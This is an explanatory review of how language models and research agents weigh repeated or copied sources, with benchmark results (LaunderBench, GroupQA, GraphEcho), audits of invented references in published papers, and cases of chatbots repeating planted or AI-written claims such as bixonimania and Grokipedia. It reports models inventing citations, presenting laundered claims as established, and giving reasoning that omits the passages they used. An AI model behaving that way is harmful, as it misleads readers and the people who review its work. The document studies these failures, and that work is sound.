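The log also needs a copy of the text the agent received, with the date and a note of whether it was a preview, an extract or the full page. The researchers who tested AI-Q used the pages saved in its log instead of downloading them again, so paywalls and later edits couldn't affect the result. They couldn't test TrajectoryKit's search snippets because they had no copy of the pages behind them.

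Every intermediate note should have its own entry, with citations attached to individual sentences. MS-Agent's research notes list sources only for the note as a whole, and TrajectoryKit's researcher gives no citation markers. The study therefore had to treat each sentence as citing every source available to its writer. This rule hides missing citations, and it may be one reason hallucinations make up so many of the recorded errors in those components.

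A useful log must also distinguish what the software observed from what a model asserted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, sorts the links in a log by how they came about. The software can record directly that the agent opened a page and then wrote a note, but a person or another model has to judge later whether the page supports the note. A citation written by the agent is only the agent's own declaration, which the survey ranks as the weakest kind of link. The agent's written reasoning belongs in the same class, because a model can mention passages it didn't use and leave out ones it did.

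Even a detailed log is reliable only if whoever keeps it is trustworthy, and no system in the survey is reported to have any protection against later changes to its log. Outsiders often can't see a log at all. For example, Google's Gemini Deep Research returns a report and its links through its API but no browsing steps, so Singha Roy and colleagues had to leave its row blank in their table of opened pages.

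## Do language models mistake repetition for independent evidence?

A research agent can open every page it cites, keep a full log of its work and still overstate its evidence by counting copies as separate sources. A simplified version of a test in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and any single report on it is right 65% of the time. One supporting report raises the probability that the claim is true to 65%. Three supporting reports from people who each checked the facts raise it to 86%, because each report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35. But if the second and third reports copy the first, the probability stays at 65%.

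Real web pages don't come with such figures, so most tests use a rougher measure, which is whether a model calls a claim settled because several pages repeat it. Older and smaller models usually do, while the strongest models of mid-2026 mostly don't. But some models that looked just as careful were reacting to the wording of the original page, and when that page sounded more official, they often accepted copies of it.

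### How LaunderBench works

LaunderBench, which Jiao and colleagues released in November 2026, has 100 main scenarios on 20 subjects, such as the founding years of towns and the rules of traditional games. Each scenario has a question and five short web pages. One page is the weak origin of a claim, and the other four repeat the claim confidently. There are five kinds of weak origin: a guess on an anonymous forum, a blogger's hunch, an unsourced wiki edit, an article from a content farm, and a piece of fiction or satire that later writers took as fact. Everything in the scenarios is invented, so a model can't answer from memory.

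Every page lists what it cites. The citations form one of three shapes, with O as the origin:

```
Linear:              P1 → P2 → P3 → P4 → O
Star:                P1 → O    P2 → O    P3 → O    P4 → O
Fake corroboration:  P1 → P2 → O    P3 → P4 → O
```

The four pages about Karneth bronze form a star, with each page relying directly on the blogger's hunch. In fake corroboration, two lines of citation look separate but lead back to the same source.

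A model that doubted everything would do well on these scenarios, so the test includes two kinds of control. In one, a page carries an editor's note that the figure is unverified and comes from a single unsupported source. In the other, at least two independent primary records support the claim. For Karneth bronze, the records are a laboratory's measurement of the melting point and a certified entry in an alloy registry. Of the 100 scenarios, 96 have a control with independent records.

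The instructions tell the model to answer the question, state how well established the answer is, and be accurate about the strength of the evidence. GPT-4.1-mini then classifies each answer by whether it presents the claim as established, calls it uncertain, traces it to a weak origin, or doesn't commit to it. Only the first kind counts as citation laundering, so a model can give the figure and still pass if it adds a suitable warning.

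Claude Opus wrote the scenarios, GPT-5.5 screened them and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, but all three were also among the models tested. Jiao and colleagues therefore had two stronger models judge 2,072 of the answers again. Each agreed with GPT-4.1-mini about 98% of the time on whether an answer presented the claim as established. Five volunteers also labelled 112 answers, and their majority verdict on this question always matched that of the machine judges.

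### The answers of twelve models

The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model presented the claim as established. A careful model should score low in the first two columns and high in the third.

| Model | Weak origin | Weak origin with a warning | Independent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 4% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 1% | 100% |
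| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 92% |

GPT-4o-mini called almost every claim established unless a page contained an explicit warning. The six models with the highest rates justified 79% of their faulty answers by citing agreement among several pages.

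Almost every model heeded the editor's note, so the models that failed could use a warning when given one. Whether a model heeds the note depends partly on the instructions. When Jiao and colleagues removed the request to assess the evidence and asked only for an answer, GPT-4o-mini overlooked the note in 28 of 100 scenarios, up from 4.

How often GPT-4.1 accepted the weak claim also depended on the shape of the citations. It accepted the claim in 33 of 34 linear chains, 22 of 33 cases of fake corroboration and 7 of 33 stars. In a star, four citations point to the same page, which probably makes the shared origin easier to notice.

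Cheap models don't always fail. GPT-5-mini, which was outside the main group of twelve, accepted none of the weak claims and all 96 of the well-supported ones. Its predecessor in the same price range, o4-mini, accepted 32 of the weak claims.

Claude Sonnet's 79% in the last column is partly due to the artificial setting. It did not approve 20 of the 96 well-supported claims, and 13 of those responses gave the pages' placeholder web addresses, which ended in ".example", as a reason. When asked only to answer the question, it accepted 94 of the 96.

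The exact rates depend heavily on where the scenarios came from. o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote another 30 scenarios, and the five most careful models in the table accepted none of the weak claims in either new set. But GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 96% to 37% on o3's scenarios and 47% on Gemini's, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 70% to 7% on o3's. The division between careful and careless commercial models therefore seems dependable, but a figure such as 96% shouldn't be read as the chance that a model will repeat a weak claim from the web.

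### Changing only the citations

The table suggests that Claude Haiku and Sonnet detect shared origins about as well as GPT-5.5, although a model could pass without following any citations. The weak and well-supported scenarios differ in the text of the original pages as well as in the citations, so a model could pass by noticing the blogger's admission that he has no data.

Jiao and colleagues separated the two explanations with a rewiring test. They built 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page has the same neutral style. Both versions of a pair have the same claim, the same page texts and the same number of citations. Only two of the citations point to different pages, so that in one version the claim traces back to a single registry entry and in the other to two independent entries. These are the numbers of claims, out of 100, that each model presented as established:

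| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 | +89 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 | +59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 | +11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 | +9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 | +7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72 | 66 | −6 |
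| Qwen3-30B | 76 | 69 | −7 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus responded decisively to the citations. Haiku had accepted 2 of the 100 weak claims in the main test, but here it accepted 68 of the claims with a shared origin. Sonnet went from none to 53. Both models did slightly better with two origins than with one, but Haiku's difference could be due to chance and Sonnet's was barely statistically significant. Opus accepted only half of the claims even when their support was independent.

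In a second version of the test, the original pages were personal notes instead of registry entries, and their author called the figure a guess not based on any measurement. No model then accepted more than 4 of the 100 claims, whether they had one origin or two. So the wording of the original pages affected all twelve models, while the citations had a decisive effect on only three.

This matters because many weak original sources carry no explicit warning that they are weak. The encyclopedia's first statement about the depth of Lake Orn was a plain sentence with no footnote. A model that discounts claims only when they come with such a warning would have no reason to doubt it.

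The rewiring test doesn't prove that the other models never look at citations. An entry in an official register is fairly good evidence by itself, and a model that considers one entry sufficient will call the claim established in both versions. It would score the same as a model that ignored the citations.

### Recognising a shared origin without using it

Some models correctly identified the shared origin when asked but disregarded it in their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash named and counted the origins correctly in 84 of the 100 scenarios with a shared origin, yet presented 98 of the claims as established. GPT-4.1 identified the origins correctly in 91 scenarios and accepted 89 of the claims. Claude Haiku named and counted the origins correctly in only 17 scenarios, and most of its errors were in the count. In one answer, it called two entries "a chain of independent sources" even though one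 depended on the other. Giving GPT-4o-mini the map of citations barely helped, but telling it outright that the origin was weak did help.

Other models had trouble with the first step. Jiao and colleagues wrote stories in which news passes from a witness along a chain of people. The models had to identify who heard it directly from the witness and who heard it from someone else. GPT-4o-mini wrongly classified 44 of 60 people as having heard it directly. GPT-4o made no such mistakes when it read the story as prose, but made 29 when it received an explicit list of who told whom. An explicit list of links is therefore not always enough, even for a model that can work out the same links from a story.

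A model that relies on the original page's wording also needs that page among its sources. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, when the original page was present with its caveat, GPT-4o-mini presented 2 claims as established and Haiku presented none. When that page was removed, leaving only the confident copies, GPT-4o-mini presented 23 as established and Haiku 5.

Research agents can easily create this situation through the searches they choose. Jiao and colleagues ran GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, with a simulated search engine. In 120 runs, the agent never retrieved the original page, although the pages it retrieved cited that page. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in all 60 of its runs. Haiku did so in 4 of 60, so poor searching makes the problem worse for some models but does not make it inevitable.

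### Twenty real incidents

Jiao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus on twenty documented cases of circular reporting or copying. The first ten include the Casio watch, the Brazilian aardvark, the Scottish inventor of the toaster and Dave Gorman's hitchhike. The second ten include a supposed Cameroonian origin for Amelia Bedelia, a character in American children's books. Archived pages confirm that six of the second ten are cases of citogenesis.

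The models first saw only pages that repeated the false claim. In later rounds they also saw a page that exposed it or, for the second set, the unsourced Wikipedia revision in which it first appeared. The table counts the claims that each model presented as established:

| Pages shown | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First ten: copies only | 5 | 0 |
| First ten: copies and a page exposing the claim | 0 | 0 |
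| Second ten: copies only | 7 | 1 |
| Second ten: copies and the original Wikipedia revision | 7 | 0 |
| Second ten: copies and a page exposing the claim | 1 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini did no better when it saw the original revision, which it treated as another source that agreed. A page exposing the error helped it a lot, but a false claim can go years without such a page, as the false release year for the Casio watch did.

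The results are hard to interpret because these incidents are famous. Opus described eight of the first ten claims as debunked when the pages contained only the claim, so it must have remembered the cases from its training. The set is also small and hand-picked. It confirms that the failure can occur with real pages, but it can't show how often a research agent would encounter such a claim or how Opus would handle one that nobody had yet exposed.

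### Copies, new wordings and a note about the source

News organisations often reprint the same agency story, so counting publications can greatly exaggerate the evidence for a claim. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether language models make this mistake when judging whether claims are true or false. The models saw 80 false claims about invented people, each supported by one or more reports from invented outlets. In some sets the reports were identical, and in others they expressed the claim in different words. In some cases a note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

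This is the share of the false claims that each model accepted:

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies with the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
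| Ten copies with the note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

Without any report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, which is reasonable because nothing in the prompt distinguished the two, so the important comparisons are between the rows. Two extra copies of a report add no evidence, yet they raised acceptance by 65 percentage points for Llama and 69 for phi4.

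Gemini Flash accepted the claim in a single report 93% of the time, so repetition could raise that rate only slightly. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with repetition, too small a change to rule out chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. Different wording is weak evidence of independence, because a newspaper can rewrite an agency story without checking anything.

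The number of outlets also influenced the smaller models. Llama accepted none of the claims when the three copies came from a single outlet, and phi4 accepted 62% instead of 90%. Oddly, both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because phi4 accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

The note had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. With the note, Gemini Pro accepted none of the claims, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. If it had counted the copies as one source, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with one report. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning. When they allowed "unsure" as an answer, Gemini Pro chose it for every claim with the note, which is a more sensible response to a single unverified story.

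Notes also worked less well on reworded reports. When told that three different wordings were rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro still accepted 36% of the false claims and Gemini Flash accepted 97%. An alternative is to remove detected copies before a model sees the evidence. In a separate simulation by the same researchers, this reduced the number of false claims accepted.

### Paraphrases against different documents

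The experiments with invented people have no independent reports to compare with the copies. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) makes that kind of comparison using GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents from Google searches, an average of nine per question.

For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that opposed each model's unaided answer. The documents were either all different or all paraphrases of a single document. A model that gave more weight to independent support should have changed its answer more often when the documents were different, but all four changed their answers more often when given paraphrases. Different documents changed between 62.9 and 67.6% of the answers, depending on the model, and paraphrases changed between 69.8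 and 76.5%.

The gaps for individual models range from 6 to 12 percentage points. With only 200 questions, some of the smaller gaps could be partly due to chance, though all four are in the same direction. The answers that changed did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 70B, one or two different documents were more persuasive than the same number of paraphrases, but paraphrases were more persuasive in larger numbers.

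Disagreement among the sources reduced the effect. When the models started with one document on each side, they changed their answers less often, and Llama gave more weight to new documents than to paraphrases. Some of the smaller models still favoured paraphrases. An agent therefore has reason to search for opposing evidence even when its first results agree.

GroupQA removes web addresses and dates, so the models could detect repetition only by noticing that several documents made the same argument. A research agent would normally have more clues. The study also casts doubt on checking an agent by asking what persuaded it. On another 200 questions, Llama had to name the document whose removal would change its answer most. Naphade then removed the documents one at a time and found that Llama had named the right one in only 26% of cases.

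### Agents that keep returning to the same study

Repetition can also waste an agent's time. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that explore a knowledge graph, a network of linked pieces of information. The same experiment may appear in the graph as a result, a conclusion and a row in a table, and an agent can reach it by several routes. *GraphEcho* uses 800 invented claims, 200 of them in the final test.

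In the first part, models received all the evidence at once and were asked how likely the claim was. The five-route and five-study versions used identical wording and differed only in whether the findings came from one study or five.

| Model | One study, one route | One study, five routes | Five studies, one route each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
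| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-4B's confidence was almost as high after one study repeated five times as after five separate studies. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini correctly distinguished the two cases, and their confidence even fell somewhat when a study was repeated. But Qwen3-8B reported five sources where there was one, so a model's reported source count can be wrong even when its confidence changes sensibly.

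In the second part, agents had six moves to explore the graph and decide whether the evidence supported the claim, opposed it or was mixed. The graph contained one supporting study and one opposing study, so the correct answer was "mixed". The researchers then added four more routes to the supporting study. The share of repeated visits rose for all four agents, by amounts ranging from 5.8 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 38.8 for Qwen3-4B.

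The effect on accuracy was less consistent. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 62 points and Qwen3-4B's by 11, while the other two models improved. GPT-5-mini probably lost accuracy because it found fewer of the studies. The share it found fell by 31 points, which in a graph with two studies means that it missed one of them in about an additional 62% of runs. In those runs, it apparently never reached the opposing study, so it couldn't detect that the evidence was mixed.

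Across a wider set of graphs, Qwen3-4B gave the correct answer 43% of the time. Adding source identifiers or telling the model to count distinct sources did not help, with accuracy at 42% in both cases. Merging the duplicate routes before the agent started raised accuracy to 83%. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to avoid repeated visits, which raised accuracy to 87%, but the trained agent often stopped early and found fewer of the available studies. On claims from real scientific abstracts, its accuracy was 3.6 points lower than before the training.

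Groups of agents that share their evidence show the same weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents using the same documents may supply much less independent information than three messages suggest. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that majority votes and a judge's review of the same posts still accepted unsupported claims more than half the time.

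### Newer models and visible citations

Jiao and colleagues tested the models in LaunderBench between 28 June and 29 July 2026, and companies have since replaced several of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the last models added, accepted none of the 100 weak claims and all 96 well-supported ones. In the rewiring test, it accepted 18 claims with a shared origin and 99 with two independent origins.

Newer models don't always respond more strongly to independence. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the reports were independent. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but those of the newer GPT-6 Sol by only 0.7. Sol consistently sided with the source that had the better accuracy record, so independence may have had no chance to affect its choices. The questions have no correct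 answer, so a small change isn't necessarily a mistake.

Shao and colleagues compared newer models' answers with exact probabilities. They described 2,976 imaginary situations in which two sources each supply three reports, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. They told the models how strongly the reports from one source depend on one another. If the reports are full copies, three that agree should count as exactly one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly every situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three full copies as 2.9 reports, almost as if they were independent. GPT-6 Luna instead gave too little weight to reports in general.

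The settings may explain part of the gap, because Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off. The task is also closer to a probability exercise than to research on the web. In a follow-up, the prompt described the degree of dependence in words instead of giving the exact figure, so Opus could no longer calculate the exact answer. It still made a good estimate, counting three agreeing reports from a weakly dependent source as 1.86 reports when the exact value was 1.70.

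A more serious limitation is that most of these experiments give the model the information about shared sources. LaunderBench lists every page's citations, and the results barely changed when the citations appeared in ordinary sentences instead. But at Lake Orn, the newspaper copied the encyclopedia without citing it, so even a model that followed every visible citation could trace the claim only as far as the newspaper.

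## How does AI-written text create new citation loops?

Google Scholar has listed 43 citations to "Education Governance and Datafication", a paper that doesn't exist. The paper is attributed to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, real researchers who have published on related subjects. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) describes how Williamson later traced the works that cite it. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) recounts asking the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. The chatbot answered that it existed and pointed to a page from another journal, which had cited the invented reference.

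Either a person or a language model could have started this loop. When a model starts one, the process has five steps:

| Step | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A model makes up a statement, or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist | Measured for references |
| Publication | An author puts it in a paper, report or web page without checking it | Measured for references in papers |
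| Indexing | A search service creates an entry for the invented paper | Growth measured |
| Copying | Later authors cite it | Single cases |
| Retrieval | A chatbot or research agent finds it and treats it as outside evidence | Single cases and one small test |

### How often models invent references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent references, the first step in a loop, in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web access, to supply it. In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give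 were invented.

A model can also cite a real paper but get the details wrong. When the title and identifier belonged to a real paper, the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had made up the others.

These rates don't show how many fabricated references reach print, because authors can catch them first, though that check can fail. Maxim Topaz, who led the study, told Lin (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese newspaper interview, that he once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references. A journal editor then questioned a reference that the chatbot had added, and it turned out to be fake.

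### The audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many invented references get published by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and the social science repository SSRN) and a random 10% of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

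A program searched for each title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to news stories, reports and other non-academic works, and the program looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because the catalogues lacked them or the software had misread them. The researchers treated that earlier rate as background error and counted only the rise above it:

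```
invented references in a month
  = references in that month
    × (unmatched share that month − unmatched share in November 2022)
```

The full calculation also adjusts for changes in which journals and conferences the papers cite. These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Papers checked, 2020–2025 | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
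| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central count must have been scaled up from the 10% sample, since 0.27% of the sample's references would be fewer than a thousand a month. The SSRN count looks low because it implies about 40,000 references that month, a tenth of the collection's average. Either most of that month's references were unusable or the count is wrong.

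The researchers used a fitted growth curve to extend the monthly counts to December and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. They call the estimate conservative, and the matching rules support that. Misspelled titles could still count as matches, and the audit left out references without a title (18.2% of the total). According to the supplement by Zhao and colleagues, the program also accepted any Google Scholar entry with at least three citations as a real work. "Education Governance and Datafication" would therefore have passed, and the audit misses the invented references that are cited most.

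The estimate is less conservative in two other respects, because it uses projections for the last months of the year and assumes that language models caused the whole rise in unmatched titles. To check the second assumption, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share they found to be invented broadly agreed with the estimates.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 percentage points. Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Small teams and less experienced authors were also more likely to cite invented work. Last authors on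 affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. In biomedicine, the highest-impact journals had lower rates and the lowest-impact journals had higher ones, with no clear trend in between.

Neither moderation nor peer review removes most invented references. arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists. The manuscripts they reject do contain more invented references (2.2% of all references by August 2025), but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references in submissions still got through. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. That figure covers only preprints that a journal accepted, so it doesn't count invented references that were kept out because a journal rejected the paper.

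### The Lancet letter

In a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet*, a team also led by Topaz reported a far smaller total. The team scanned about 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Most of these papers had one or two, but in a paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, all credited to real urologists.

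| Period | Papers with an invented reference | Invented references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of the year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, 57% more than the 10.6 for other types. Topaz told Lin that reviews have longer reference lists and that researchers often use AI to summarise literature. Since the rate is per paper, the longer lists could account for much of the difference even if each reference in a review were no more likely to be fake.

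Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, a press announcement from the University of Eastern Finland, a co-author's university. Many of those papers were only months old, so some corrections may simply have been slow.

### Why the two totals differ

The larger total covers more collections, but that explains only part of the gap, because the audits also report different rates for PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 50 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means more than 1,000 invented references per 10,000 papers, at least twenty times the highest rate in the *Lancet* letter.

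The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* team looked for a narrower kind of fabricated reference. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the team checked only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier, so a fabricated reference could be counted only if it carried the identifier of an unrelated real paper. Topaz and colleagues confirm that the audit flagged these mismatched references. Zhao and colleagues searched by title, so they could catch fabricated references without any identifier.

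The *Lancet* team also confirmed references one by one. About 91% of the flagged references were fabricated, but *Practical Neurology* notes that the validation didn't measure how many the system missed. The count of 4,046 is therefore close to a minimum, while the 146,932 figure is a statistical estimate that could include titles that went unmatched for other reasons.

In both audits, the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, but the two teams explain it differently. The *Lancet* team points to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers usually take from submission to publication, which would delay the effect of chatbots released in late 2022 and 2023. But the rise on the preprint servers began at about the same time, and preprints don't have that publication delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that AI search tools and research assistants, which became available later, began to supply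 the citations.

Smaller audits in computing also found increases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent of the three. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a rise from 3 invented references to 17 between the 2025 and 2026 meetings of a computing education conference. In that study, a manual check confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references across all venues, so a program's initial list can be very misleading.

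The audit *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) retracts its earlier main result, that 17% of citations in AI survey papers led nowhere, because errors in reading PDF files can look just like invented references. Zhao and colleagues' method should cancel out such errors as long as they stay equally common over time.

### Invented papers with real citations

Researchers were citing invented papers before language models could write them. The publisher Elsevier once made up a reference to show authors how to format one, and some authors apparently left it in their manuscripts. *The mystery of the phantom reference* found nearly 400 articles citing the made-up paper in Web of Science, a major citation index. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) reported that the total had passed 500.

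Some of the papers citing "Education Governance and Datafication" are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Tay suspects that people created the reference by mixing up real works or copying them carelessly, but warns that the citing papers come from poor sources and that their dates may be wrong. Language models could have added more citations later. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a paper that examines this reference and argues that models recombine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways. If so, several authors may have received the same fake reference from separate chatbot sessions, and the 43 citations needn't all come from one mistake.

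Google Scholar makes such a reference look more credible. When it finds a reference that matches no document, it can create an entry marked "[CITATION]" from the reference alone and count the works that cite it. Many of these entries are for real books and articles that aren't online, so readers can't dismiss them all. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references with only this kind of entry, or only a mention in another paper, has risen steeply in all four collections since 2024. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which supply many academic search tools, don't appear to create such entries.

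An index can also attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. Naddaf and Quill describe one case in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited his work. He didn't recognise the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Such a mismatch gives a real author an undeserved citation, and anyone who checks only whether the link works will miss that the reference was invented.

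It isn't clear how often later authors copy the invented references. According to the University of Eastern Finland's announcement, other articles have cited some of the 18 invented references in the paper. In his interview with Lin, Topaz instead describes later work citing the *papers that contain* invented references. Those papers exist and may report real results, so citing one doesn't necessarily pass on an invented reference.

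### Chatbots that cite invented or AI-written pages

A false claim can spread the same way as a false reference. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and colleagues invented bixonimania, a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. They planted it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. Futurism reported that within weeks, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real.

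*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted the paper after the hoax came to light. Of the documented cases, this is the closest to a complete loop, because chatbots can now find the condition in a journal article as well as in the preprints. But people deliberately wrote the original documents, and it isn't known whether the three researchers found the preprints through a chatbot or an ordinary search.

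Grokipedia supplies AI-written text on a much larger scale. Elon Musk launched this online encyclopedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, and AI systems write and edit its articles. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times in response to just over a dozen queries from *The Guardian*, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. The citations appeared on obscure subjects, where a user would have the most trouble finding a second source, rather than on widely discussed ones.

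Other chatbots use Grokipedia too, but may give it different weight. An analyst quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* found that Google's AI Overviews usually list it alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among the first sources.

A Grokipedia article may have good sources, so citing one isn't always a mistake. But some of Grokipedia's sources are very weak. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* counted 34 citations of InfoWars, a conspiracy site. When a chatbot cites Grokipedia for a claim from such a site, the reader sees an encyclopedia's name instead of the original source. *The Guardian*'s small test shows that ChatGPT draws on AI-written pages, but it doesn't establish how often this leads to errors. It also doesn't show a closed loop, in which Grokipedia would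 cite a page that took the claim from Grokipedia or from a chatbot using it.

### An official report, and the response to fake references

Invented sources have also entered government documents, which neither of the large audits covers. In July 2025, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on its system for automatically penalising welfare recipients. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote the report under a contract worth 440,000 Australian dollars. After a tip, reporters from the *Australian Financial Review* confirmed that it contained fabricated quotations, legal references and articles. The department's own review later identified more than 50 suspect citations, according to GPTZero, which sells a citation checker. A research agent would normally rank a report on a government website as a strong source, and if it copied an invented reference without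 opening it, it would pass that reference on under the department's name.

Publishers and preprint servers have been slow to respond. *Cureus* retracted the bixonimania paper, but the *Lancet* audit found that almost no affected papers had been corrected or retracted by early 2026. arXiv had introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors by the time The Decoder covered the audit later that spring in *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

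Topaz's team wants publishers to check every reference automatically before peer review and to screen the papers they have already published. Topaz thinks the checks before review are technically ready and held back mainly by cost and habit. He thinks screening published papers is harder because no institution is willing to take responsibility for cleaning up millions of them.

The checks also have to confirm that each reference matches a real work. Tay notes that the tools some journals use test only the format of a reference and whether its identifier works, so an invented reference without an identifier passes. An invented reference with another work's identifier also passes, unless the tool compares the title with the identifier's record. In the test of 26 models, one response gave the title of a real heart study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. A tool that searches Google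 Scholar by title must not treat a "[CITATION]" entry as proof that the work exists.

### Is this a new kind of citogenesis?

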